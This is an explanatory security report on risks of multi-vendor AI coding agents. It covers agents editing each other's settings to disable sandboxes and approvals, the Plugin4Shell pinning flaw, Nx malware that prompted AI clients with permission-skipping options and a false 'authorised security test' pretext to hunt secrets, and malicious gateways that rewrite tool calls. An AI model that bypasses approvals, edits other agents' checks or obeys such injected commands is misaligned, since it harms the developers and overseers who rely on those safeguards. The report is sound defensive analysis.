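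These settings would have blocked the changes that Kaplan's agents made, but Kaplan warns that companies have to install and configure them, since neither Claude Code nor Codex blocks everything by default. Administrators also have to restrict which MCP servers may run, because forbidding the most permissive modes would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, which added a program to Claude Code's list without changing the mode. Copilot's managed settings include a list for restricting MCP servers, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*.

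The location from which a client loads machine-wide settings also needs protection. In *One Writable Folder, Every User Compromised*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026) found that Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI all loaded these settings from a Windows location where any ordinary user could create files. One user could therefore plant settings that ran commands as every other user of that computer, including administrators. In Codex, the planted file could also turn off the sandbox and approvals.

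Anthropic moved its settings to a protected folder and emailed the affected customers in advance. By June 2026, OpenAI had confirmed the problem without committing to a fix, Google had promised only a change to its documentation, and Cursor had given no formal reply. Until a vendor fixes this, administrators can create the settings folder themselves and restrict who can write to it.

An administrator has to repeat this work for every vendor, because each client enforces only its own rules. Copilot and Claude Code use the same name for the setting that forbids skipping approvals, but changing it in one has no effect on the other. VS Code can run Copilot, Claude and Codex side by side, but Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns: "Don't assume that a setting for one harness protects another." Claude and Codex cannot enforce Copilot's managed controls, so VS Code disables both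 agents when those controls apply. An administrator can make an exception, but the two agents then run without Copilot's restrictions. A company that wants all three needs three policies, and has to check each one again when its vendor changes the product.

### Separate workspaces and accounts

Rehberger recommends isolating each agent's configuration from other agents. The simplest way is to give each agent its own working copy of the project, but this separates only the project files. An agent may still be able to edit settings in the developer's home folder. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, sessions in separate copies also always run without asking for approval in VS Code's window for managing agents, so a developer who uses separate copies there loses that protection.

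Separate user accounts or containers provide a stronger barrier, because the operating system can stop Codex's account from writing to Claude Code's files regardless of either model's output. None of the researchers tested this arrangement against the cross-agent attack. The separation must also be complete. PentestGPT used containers, but a shared folder still let its worker agent reach the settings. Even with complete separation, Codex can commit a changed Claude Code project settings file to its own branch, and the file reaches Claude Code once someone merges the branch. Agents in separate workspaces should therefore exchange work through pull requests, where a reviewer can reject any change to a settings file.

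### Approval for changes to any agent's configuration

Rehberger thinks the most practical approach is for agents to ask for approval before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot, as settings files and folders usually do. This rule covers most clients, including new ones, without a list of vendors. It would also produce approval requests for many harmless edits, adding to the fatigue that AI Now warned about.

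VS Code users can partly guard against this by adding every vendor's settings folder to the patterns that require approval. Microsoft cautions that this applies only to supported editing tools. An agent may still change the same file through a terminal command, and modes that approve everything skip the request. Making a folder read-only avoids this weakness. Codex's sandbox does this for its own settings folder, but OpenAI does not list other vendors' folders as having the same protection.

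The instruction files AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md are harder to protect. Their names do not start with a dot, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI includes them among the protected files, and developers often want agents to update them. VS Code reads both by default, according to Microsoft's *AI settings reference*. An edit to either file cannot switch off a sandbox by itself, but it can change the instructions the next agent receives. A team can require a person to approve changes to these files before a merge, but agents that share a folder may read the new instructions before anyone commits them.

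## One flaw or package that reaches several vendors' agents: Plugin4Shell and the Nx compromise

Companies often buy from several suppliers so that one supplier's failure does not affect everything. With AI agents, this helps only if the products fail separately. In 2026, researchers found the same mistake in four vendors' agent clients. A year earlier, an attacker had hidden malware in a popular package, and the malware tried to use whichever vendors' clients it found on a developer's machine.

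### How Plugin4Shell defeated pinning

A plugin is an add-on for an agent client and can contain instructions, scripts and MCP servers. Clients install plugins from marketplaces, catalogues that list where to download each one, often from a repository that the plugin's author controls. According to Red Hat (2026), plugins run outside any sandbox, with all of the user's permissions. If a plugin has no fixed version, reinstalling it fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment, so an attacker who takes over the repository can replace harmless code with malware.

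Pinning is meant to prevent this. Git, the program that manages most code repositories, gives each saved version (called a commit) a 40-character identifier, or hash. A marketplace can review a plugin once and record the hash of the reviewed commit. The client should then install only that commit. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation describes pinned Copilot plugins as immune to later changes to the repository's branches.

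In September 2026, the security company AIR showed that four clients requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* names Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The attack on the first three works as follows:

1. The attacker gains control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account.
2. The attacker creates a branch with malicious code, names it after the hash of the reviewed commit, and makes it the repository's default branch.
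3. The client asks Git for the hash. The name now matches both a branch and a commit, and Git selects the branch.
4. The client installs the malicious code and reports that it installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI used a different command. It downloaded the correct commit and then opened it through FETCH_HEAD, Git's label for the latest download. An attacker could redirect that step by naming the repository's default branch FETCH_HEAD.

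AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a client can install the altered plugin automatically. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, but AIR's earlier research counted 925 agent add-ons hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. GitHub also rejects branch names that look like hashes, so the attack on the first three clients needs a plugin stored on another service. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, so it has an interest in the subject, but Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the flaw.

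### Why separate teams made the same mistake

The flaw probably arose because all four teams relied on Git to enforce the pin. A hash normally identifies one commit, so requesting it seems sufficient. The request goes wrong only if a branch has the same name as the hash. Nobody has an ordinary reason to name a branch that way, so routine testing would not reveal the problem. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the missing check is one line that compares the installed commit with the pin after the download and stops if they differ. Google's team used a different command and still left out this check, which suggests a shared assumption more than copied code.

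Plugin4Shell was one of several flaws that researchers found in multiple vendors' products in 2026. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a flaw discovered by Wiz, a cloud security company. GhostApproval used a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, to bypass the assistants' approval requests. *AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) described a group of browser flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious web pages could use them to steal credentials and get agents to disable their own safeguards. The Windows settings flaw that Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber found in four clients is another example.

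Products can also share a flaw because they share code. In *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability*, Fort described links with hidden commands that could run when a user clicked the links in Cursor, VS Code or Google's Antigravity. Cursor and Antigravity are both built on VS Code's open-source code, so they probably inherited the flaw from it.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared plugin format. It lets a company review one plugin for several clients, but it also lets an attacker write one malicious plugin for all of them. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) summarises a test of 2,826 malicious skills (packaged instructions for agents). About 96% of the attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI, and 72% to 74% still worked on Alibaba's Qwen Code.

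### Four vendors, four repair dates

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Client | Repair | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but its release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check |
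| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the client and will not patch it |

There have been no later public reports of a Copilot fix, though GitHub could have released one without announcing it, as Anthropic did. No vendor appears to have publicly disputed AIR's description of the flaw as high-severity. Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four vendors, as was also the case after Comment and Control.

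Suppose a company uses four vendors' clients that share a flaw, the vendors release fixes 2, 3, 20 and 40 days after attackers learn of it, and the company installs each fix immediately. The average wait is about 16 days, but if every agent can change the shared repository, the repository stays exposed for 40 days because an attacker needs only one unpatched client.

The company would have been exposed for 2 days if it had used only the fastest vendor's client, and for 40 days if it had used only the slowest vendor's or all four. When every client shares a flaw, adding clients can lengthen the exposure but never shorten it, unless the company switches some of them off.

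Having several vendors helps when a company needs to switch clients off. If the company disables the two slowest clients on the first day, it cuts the exposure to 3 days and its developers still have two agents. A company that uses only the slowest client has to stop using agents or accept the full 40 days of exposure.

To do this, the company has to know about the flaw. Anthropic released its Plugin4Shell fix three months before AIR published its findings, and during that time customers had little reason to disable the other clients. Attackers may have had an earlier clue, because OpenAI's public changelog listed plugin hash verification as a change in a Codex version that AIR tested five weeks before publication. Anyone who read that entry could have checked whether rival clients had the same gap. Gemini CLI will not get a fix, so a company that uses plugins with it remains exposed until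 it removes the client.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. Developers get it from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. An attacker published malicious versions of Nx there on 26 August 2025, according to *S1ngularity*, Strumpflohner's account on behalf of the maintainers.

The attacker got in through a GitHub Actions job that checked pull request titles and ran any commands they contained, with no AI involved. The maintainers had removed the job from the main branch on 22 August, a day after introducing it, but an old branch still had a copy. According to their security advisory, republished as OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), they believe the attacker opened a pull request against that branch and used the job's GitHub token to start the publishing job with an altered script. The script sent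 the attacker the npm publishing token.

When a developer installed the package, it copied environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens into a new public repository under the developer's own GitHub account. Some victims had no project that used Nx. The Nx extension for VS Code installed the latest version of the package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to trigger the theft. npm removed the malicious versions of the main package about four hours after the first one appeared.

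Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that the attack publicly exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users. GitGuardian (2025), which searches for leaked credentials, found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the repositories containing the stolen secrets. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 of these, from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. GitHub removed the repositories containing the stolen secrets, but more than a day later almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in Wiz's data still worked.

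### What the AI step added

The malware also looked for the AI clients Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It tried to start them with options that skip permission requests, and asked them to list files that might contain secrets. It could then upload those files. The attacker needed one line of code to support each extra vendor.

Wiz found at least one of the three clients on about half of victims' machines, and two or more on about 15%. GitGuardian found an AI client on 33%. Their estimates of how often the search worked were closer. Wiz found that the AI step took data in under a quarter of cases, and GitGuardian found that 95 of 366 targeted machines (26%) had produced the requested list.

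Wiz's analysis shows that refusals, which GitGuardian suggests were common, were only one reason the agents' searches failed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, refused in a similar way, while Gemini refused less often. Gemini CLI's default limits on which folders it could open blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Some clients had no credit or were misconfigured, and in many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker changed the prompt several times during the attack, and one version, which falsely described the task as an authorised security test, led to refusals.

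The AI step produced fewer than 100 valid secrets from more than 20,000 files, while the whole leak contained over 2,000 verified secrets, so ordinary code stole most of them. These results reflect the models and clients of August 2025, and newer agents could be better at searching, refusing or both. According to Pillar Security, an attacker tried the method again in 2026 by publishing a malicious editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner, with code to make local AI agents collect sensitive information.

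The token theft didn't require an agent, so mixing providers made no difference. The AI step needed only one working client, so it was an inherited failure. Having several clients may have amplified it by giving the malware more chances, but neither company compared victims who had one client with those who had several.

### Different models on the same software

Using several vendors can mean using different models, different clients or both, and these protect against different failures. Different models can help when an attack depends on a model's judgement. In the Nx attack, Claude refused more often than Gemini. This protection weakens when models make the same mistakes, which is a separate problem from shared software.

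With Plugin4Shell, the client selected the wrong code before any model could assess it, so replacing Claude with GPT inside the same client would not have helped. Using a different client would have helped only if it had the missing check, and none of the four clients did.

Agents from different vendors may also use the same family of models. Claude Code and Amazon Q, for example, both use Claude models, and their refusals in the Nx attack were similar. Using different clients can still be useful, since Gemini CLI's folder limits blocked searches that its model did not refuse.

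At most companies, agents from different vendors rely on the same underlying tools and accounts. They may all use Git, install packages from npm and run under one developer's account with the same GitHub token. Some agents also reach their models through a shared gateway, the layer affected in the LiteLLM compromise. To know whether a second vendor reduces its risk, a company has to check which of these layers the two agents share.

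### Checking the code that arrives

Plugin4Shell and the Nx compromise involved a similar weakness at installation. Plugin marketplaces recorded which commit was approved, but the clients did not compare it with the code they received. The Nx maintainers attached signed provenance to genuine packages, which linked each one to their build pipeline. The malicious versions had no signed provenance, so the maintainers could tell that they came from outside that pipeline, but npm installed unsigned packages anyway.

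A client or package manager therefore has to refuse code that fails the check. For Plugin4Shell, this means updating Claude Code and Codex to the fixed versions or later. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the client resolves the pin and installs the code. A marketplace that accepts only plugins hosted on GitHub would block the trick with hash-like names, but not the variant that affects Gemini CLI. The Nx maintainers have added provenance checks to their own tools and now require a person to confirm each release with a second login step.

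These checks show only that the code is the version someone approved or built. They would not detect malicious code that a reviewer missed.

### An internal registry

A company can also keep approved plugins and packages in its own registry. If the registry distributes stored copies, an attacker who takes over the original repository cannot change what employees receive. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes a product that does this for several vendors' agents. The product acts as a marketplace for Claude Code, and a separate JFrog tool downloads, verifies and installs approved plugins for Cursor and Codex. JFrog listed security scanning as "coming soon", so customers still had to review the plugins some other way.

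Internal registries can also keep supplying malicious packages after npm removes them, so the Nx advisory told companies to delete the malicious versions from theirs. A waiting period for new versions reduces this risk. A one-day wait would have kept internal registries from supplying any of the malicious Nx packages, because npm had removed them all by the next morning. The wait would also delay security fixes, so administrators need a way to release those early.

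The registry works only if employees cannot get around it. In November 2026, KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reported that GitHub administrators could now require Copilot's skills, hooks, MCP servers and other extensions to come through plugins. The setting covers only Copilot. It gives a company a single channel to control, but makes it more dependent on plugin pinning, for which Copilot had no reported fix.

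### A short list of approved clients

With each client it approves, a company depends on another vendor's repair schedule. It can therefore approve only the clients that it needs and can update quickly. It can also consider how fast each vendor repaired earlier flaws and whether the vendor announced the fixes. Gemini CLI would not meet these criteria for any team that uses plugins. It also helps to decide in advance who can switch off a client and which approved client the team will use while it is off.

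The list has to match what is on employees' computers. The Nx malware searched for installed clients, whether or not the developer still used them. Removing an old client, or at least logging out of it, would have prevented the malware from using it. Administrators can use managed settings to block modes that skip approvals in the remaining clients. In some Nx cases, Claude Code's confirmation prompt for such a mode was enough to stop the AI search, though the malware's ordinary code could still steal the developer's tokens.

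## Gateways between agents and model providers: malicious routers and the LiteLLM compromise

Agents from different vendors may send their model requests through the same gateway, which passes them on to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Whoever controls the gateway can read everything the agents send through it and change the commands they receive.

Gateways, which researchers also call routers or relays, include Amazon Bedrock, a service from a large cloud company; OpenRouter, a hosted service for developers; and LiteLLM, an open-source program that companies can run on their own servers. Small resellers also offer cheap access to well-known models.

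### Why mixed toolchains use gateways

Without a gateway, a company that uses four providers has to manage four sets of keys, bills and usage limits. A gateway gives the company a single bill, and each agent needs only a gateway key. It can also send requests to another provider during an outage. Adopting a gateway is easy because an existing client usually needs only a new address (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). Other users turn to gateways for lower prices, or for models that providers do not sell in their region.

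LiteLLM's container image had more than 240 million downloads by mid-2026, and OpenRouter offered more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Automated systems often download the same image many times, so the download count is a poor measure of how many companies use LiteLLM. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 25 interactive applications popular on OpenRouter let users supply their own key or gateway address.

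### The path of a request

Suppose a developer asks provider A's agent to fix a bug, and the agent uses a gateway:

1. The client encrypts its request and sends it to the gateway. The request contains the task, parts of the code, the output of earlier commands and a list of tools.
2. The gateway decrypts the request, checks the client's gateway key, chooses a provider and adds the key for that provider.
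3. The gateway forwards the request over a second encrypted connection.
4. The model replies with some text and a tool call, which is a structured request to use a tool.
5. The gateway decrypts the reply, records the usage for billing and sends the reply on to the client.
6. The client runs the command if its permission settings allow it.

The agent's connection to the gateway and the gateway's connection to the model provider both use TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages. TLS keeps outsiders from reading or altering the data on each connection, but the gateway is an endpoint of both. It handles the prompts, code, credentials and commands in readable form, and has to read at least part of each request to route it. A dishonest operator can therefore read or alter the data without breaking any encryption.

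Providers do not sign their tool calls, so the client can't tell whether the gateway changed a command and runs any correctly formatted one as if the model had produced it. Luo and colleagues call this the "response-path integrity gap". Prompt injection has to influence the model, but a gateway can alter the reply after the model has finished, so even a model that resists every injection gives no protection against this attack.

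Requests may also pass through several gateways. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives the example of a reseller that buys from a larger reseller, which uses OpenRouter. Each gateway can read and change the traffic, but the customer chose only the first and may not know about the others.

A shared gateway also weakens the separation between providers. If all four agents in the earlier example use one gateway, its operator could change the code A's agent writes, the approval B's agent gives and the commands D's agent runs in the cloud.

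### Malicious gateways on the open market

Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 gateways in *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026). They bought access to 28 from sellers on the Chinese online marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify. They collected 400 free ones from public communities.

The researchers opened an account with each gateway and connected it to a coding agent in a sandbox. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, the agent worked on tasks that normally involve shell commands, package installations and file changes. The sandbox ran every command the gateway returned and recorded network connections, file changes and unusual programs. Another agent then reviewed the suspicious runs. The researchers also let their own credentials pass through the gateways and watched for anyone using them.

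Nine gateways, one paid and eight free, changed tool calls so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package. The researchers also sent planted cloud credentials through the gateways, and someone later used those that had passed through 17 of the free ones. Another free gateway emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

Two of the nine gateways were designed to avoid detection. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the agent was running commands without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either gateway briefly would probably have found nothing wrong, and the study may have missed gateways with other triggers.

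The researchers also tested whether an honest gateway could expose its users. They set up weak gateways as decoys on 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. Outsiders found the decoys and built them into working services, whose users then unknowingly sent requests through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens (the units of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), Codex ran commands without asking for approval. An attacker in the researchers' position could have run commands on those users' machines by changing a single reply.

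These results do not represent reputable enterprise gateways. Most of the services came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and most of the free ones used one of two open-source templates. The researchers did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM and left out services available only to enterprises or by invitation. The 91% figure comes from people whose traffic reached a badly secured gateway, and they may be less careful than most. Reputable gateways can also read and change traffic, but the study does not estimate how often they misuse that ability.

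In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 gateways in October that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and that accepted a credit card or PayPal. They confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and setup requests. This is compatible with the April results, because if one paid gateway in 28 tampers with commands, a sample of 20 would contain no such gateway nearly half the time. The requests were also sent one at a time, without real credentials or running agents, so they might not have triggered a gateway that tampers only when the target is valuable.

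Wu and colleagues did find other problems. Four gateways returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same request, and at least one charged for the difference. Nine of the 20 gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's. These gateways may have substituted another model or added their own instructions, so a company may not know which model it is monitoring.

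### What happens when a gateway changes a command

The market studies looked only at gateways. In July, Fu and colleagues tested whether the agents behind them would run altered commands. They used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and the open-source client OpenCode on three real bug-fixing tasks. For each task, they recorded a normal session, then replayed it with one malicious tool call inserted at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls, 100 each for running malicious code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing harmful packages. They tried each call once on each task, for a total of 1,200 runs per combination of settings.

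The gateway tampered with the model's replies at four levels of subtlety. The crudest was to replace the whole reply, and the subtlest was to generate a new one in which the malicious call fitted smoothly into the explanation.

None of the four agents blocked any of the malicious calls at any level, a defence rate of 0%. These first tests used modes that approve everything, but the rate stayed at 0% when Fu and colleagues tried more restrictive modes. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but in this test only the model's instructions enforced that limit, so a command added after the model had replied could still run. Some products had a model check commands before they ran, but those checks went through the same gateway.

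Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person before most actions, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. Their result therefore does not show that human approval is useless. A developer might reject an unexpected download, though the subtler levels also rewrote the explanation to make the command look routine.

Developers might not notice the tampering afterwards either. With Claude Code and four models, it lowered the share of tasks completed by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that tests can also miss it. When their experimental gateway altered fixes for Django, a web framework, the code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69% of cases. A build pipeline that checks only whether the code works would accept such a change.

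Fu and colleagues next added two safeguards to Claude Code. The first was an allowlist, which let a command run only if it used approved internet domains and packages. The second was a review by another model, which the client reached directly instead of through the gateway.

| Safeguard | Malicious calls blocked | Share of all blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None blocked |
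| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

The ranges cover the four levels of tampering. Even the best reviewer let through about a third of the malicious calls at the crudest level and about half at the others. One reason is that the review did not cover edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples. The experiment used only three tasks. It also included no reviewer from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger models might do better.

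In these tests, Qwen3.6-Plus caught more of the subtler attacks as a reviewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that ran the coding agent. This is not evidence about correlated errors, because the gateway, not the coding model, wrote the malicious calls. The benefit came from giving the reviewer a separate connection. A company could get the same benefit with a second copy of the coding model, but would lose it if the reviewer used the same gateway.

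Tampering by a gateway is an inherited failure under Yang and colleagues' test because it works on a single agent. Mixing providers indirectly increases exposure to tampering, because it gives companies a reason to use a gateway and connects more agents to it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An honest operator cannot protect its users if an attacker compromises the gateway's software. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages.

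The attacker got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used and that attackers had already compromised. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that they abused one of Trivy's GitHub Actions workflows, much as the Nx attacker had done. Datadog Security Labs attributes the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Before LiteLLM, the group had also reached npm and two security companies, Aqua Security and Checkmarx.

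LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that turned a bad scanner into a bad release:

- The pipeline did not pin Trivy.
- The scan ran in the same environment as the other build steps.
- That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the exposed publishing token to Trivy. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the compromise to "dependency confusion", a trick that makes a build tool install an attacker's package in place of a company's internal one. Crosley says Liu and colleagues' paper does the same. The explanation from LiteLLM and PyPI is more convincing, because the malicious code appeared in new versions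 of the genuine package.

The malware collected SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). It encrypted them and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that the malware also looked for cryptocurrency wallets. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many servers, it tried to copy every stored secret and install a backdoor on each server.

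Version 1.82.7 had the malware hidden in the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that started the malware whenever any Python program ran on a machine with the package, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

FutureSearch, an AI research company, discovered the attack because of a bug in that file. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the file again and started another. One engineer's laptop froze with about 11,000 processes. FutureSearch's timeline shows that the laptop had installed version 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload. The engineer restarted the laptop, which stopped the malware from finishing installing its backdoor, and investigated with Claude Code. The engineer at first suspected that Claude Code was stuck in a loop, but identified the malware 27 minutes into the investigation.

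The engineer's copy of Cursor had automatically started an old MCP server that morning. The server depended on LiteLLM without specifying a version, so the installer fetched the newest one. FutureSearch also used LiteLLM elsewhere to reach models from many providers, but the infection came through this server, which the company had mostly stopped using.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the first upload until it blocked the package. PyPI's figure fits the download count better. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. That is about 780 downloads a minute over PyPI's period, but it would be almost 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, well above the usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions together.

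Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the security company CloudSEK had obtained data based on about 434,000 stolen files. CloudSEK linked the data to more than 2,500 organisations, a higher figure than the one in the headline, but this counts organisations that may have been exposed rather than confirmed thefts.

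The attack did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official container image, which used pinned packages. The malware stole credentials, and none of the investigations reported that it altered models' replies. The attack therefore differed from the tampering that Liu and colleagues measured, though an attacker who can change a gateway's code could do both.

The malware needed only an installed package, so mixing providers did not cause the theft. Mixing providers could increase the damage, though, because a gateway server normally holds keys for every provider behind it.

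Ordinary precautions would have limited the damage. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations simply took the latest version. PyPI advises developers to record the exact packages they use, with hashes, and to wait a few days before installing new releases. Waiting one day would have been enough here, as it would have been for Nx. LiteLLM has since separated its scans from publishing and begun replacing long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches, like the one that had let the attacker into Nx.

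A scanner, including provider C's AI scanner in the earlier example, needs to read code but does not need permission to publish it. If provider C's scanner runs in an environment that holds other agents' credentials, anyone who compromises the scanner can take those credentials.

### What the available remedies prove

A company can avoid the risk from outside gateways by connecting each agent directly to its provider, which Crosley recommends where possible. The company then has to manage several keys and bills again, and it loses automatic switching between providers. If it keeps a gateway, it can reduce the risk in five main ways.

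| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the company still trusts | Can the gateway's operator read the traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosting | No outside company operates the gateway | Its own administrators, the software's developers and their suppliers | Yes, but the operator is the company |
| Policy checks that block by default | A command meets the company's rules | Every approved site and package | Yes |
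| Tamper-evident logs | What the client recorded receiving | The client and whoever keeps the log | Yes |
| Attested hardware | Which program handled the traffic | The hardware's maker, the people who checked the program, and the provider | No |
| Responses signed by providers | The command came unchanged from the provider | The provider and the program that checks signatures | Yes, unless the system also encrypts the content |

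#### Self-hosting

A company that runs LiteLLM on its own servers is protected from dishonest resellers but becomes responsible for keeping the software secure. A flaw disclosed in August 2026 let anyone with a valid gateway key make LiteLLM send the company's provider keys to an address of their choice. A single key from a careless contractor could expose the company's accounts with every provider. A public database of Python vulnerabilities added this flaw and ten others in LiteLLM on 1 October, though most of the eleven had been public since June. According to Crosley, versions from 1.97.0 onwards are outside the affected ranges of all eleven.

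LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0, so an administrator can check that an image came from LiteLLM.

#### Policy checks

Liu and colleagues tested a check that allows shell commands to download only from approved domains and install only approved packages. It blocked every malicious sample in their test and wrongly stopped 1% of harmless commands. A similar allowlist from Fu and colleagues blocked less than half of their malicious samples. The attacks probably explain the difference. All of Liu and colleagues' malicious commands fetched something from an unapproved site or installed an unapproved package, while many of Fu and colleagues' samples did neither. For example, a command that adds a bug to an existing file may not mention a domain or a package.

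When Liu and colleagues designed attacks to evade the check, for instance by placing the harmful code on an approved site, all of the attacks got through. The researchers still consider the check the strongest protection a company can install without help from providers. They also tried scoring commands by how unusual they looked, which caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of the disguised ones.

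In Claude Code, an administrator can build such a check with a hook that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that the hook has to explicitly refuse a call to block it. If the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues as if it were absent, and in a session that doesn't ask for approval, the command runs. A wrong file path in the settings can disable the check without warning.

#### Tamper-evident logs

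Liu and colleagues also built a log that lets the client add entries and prevents anyone from removing them unnoticed. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes and records the request, the reply, a hash of the reply and the gateway's address. After an incident, the company can find out which sessions used a bad gateway and which credentials passed through it. The log does not stop an attack, and it cannot prove that the gateway changed a reply, because the client never receives the original to compare. Companies should remove passwords and keys from the entries so that attackers cannot steal them from the log.

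#### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement that contains a hash of the program in the enclave. Xie and colleagues used both features in a gateway called AEGIS. A small program on the client's machine checks the attestation and sends the request only if the hash matches that of the expected version. The gateway's operator still manages accounts and billing outside the enclave, but sees only encrypted content.

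AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described, including the theft of credentials in transit. It added about six milliseconds to each request and worked with three providers' services without requiring changes from the providers.

An attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to read the source code to judge whether it is safe and confirm that it produces the expected hash. To make this review practical, Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles readable traffic to 851 lines. When they planted ten faults in the code, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Their guarantees don't cover physical attacks on the hardware or attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, the number of tokens and the provider used.

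AEGIS passes requests on unchanged, so it does not translate between providers' formats. Mixed toolchains sometimes need that translation, for example to run one vendor's client with another vendor's model. Adding it would mean more code inside the enclave for people to check.

#### Responses signed by providers

If providers signed their models' replies, a client could verify that a command came from the model and had not been altered on the way. Both Liu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues compare this with DKIM, which lets a mail server check that an email's content has not changed since the sender's domain signed it. In Liu and colleagues' proposal, the provider would sign the tool's name, its arguments, the model's name and a one-time value from the client that prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The client would check the signature before running anything. Signing the model's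 name would also reveal whether the gateway had substituted another model.

Luo and colleagues built a version called sign-c, which signs only the parts of a reply that the client acts on. Honest gateways often reformat the rest, which would invalidate a signature over the whole message. The client also records which connections should carry signatures, so a gateway cannot avoid the check by removing the signatures. In tests on new-api, a widely used open-source gateway program, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and it increased response time by 0.0167%. The tests show that gateways can carry the signatures, but each provider would still have to start signing its replies.

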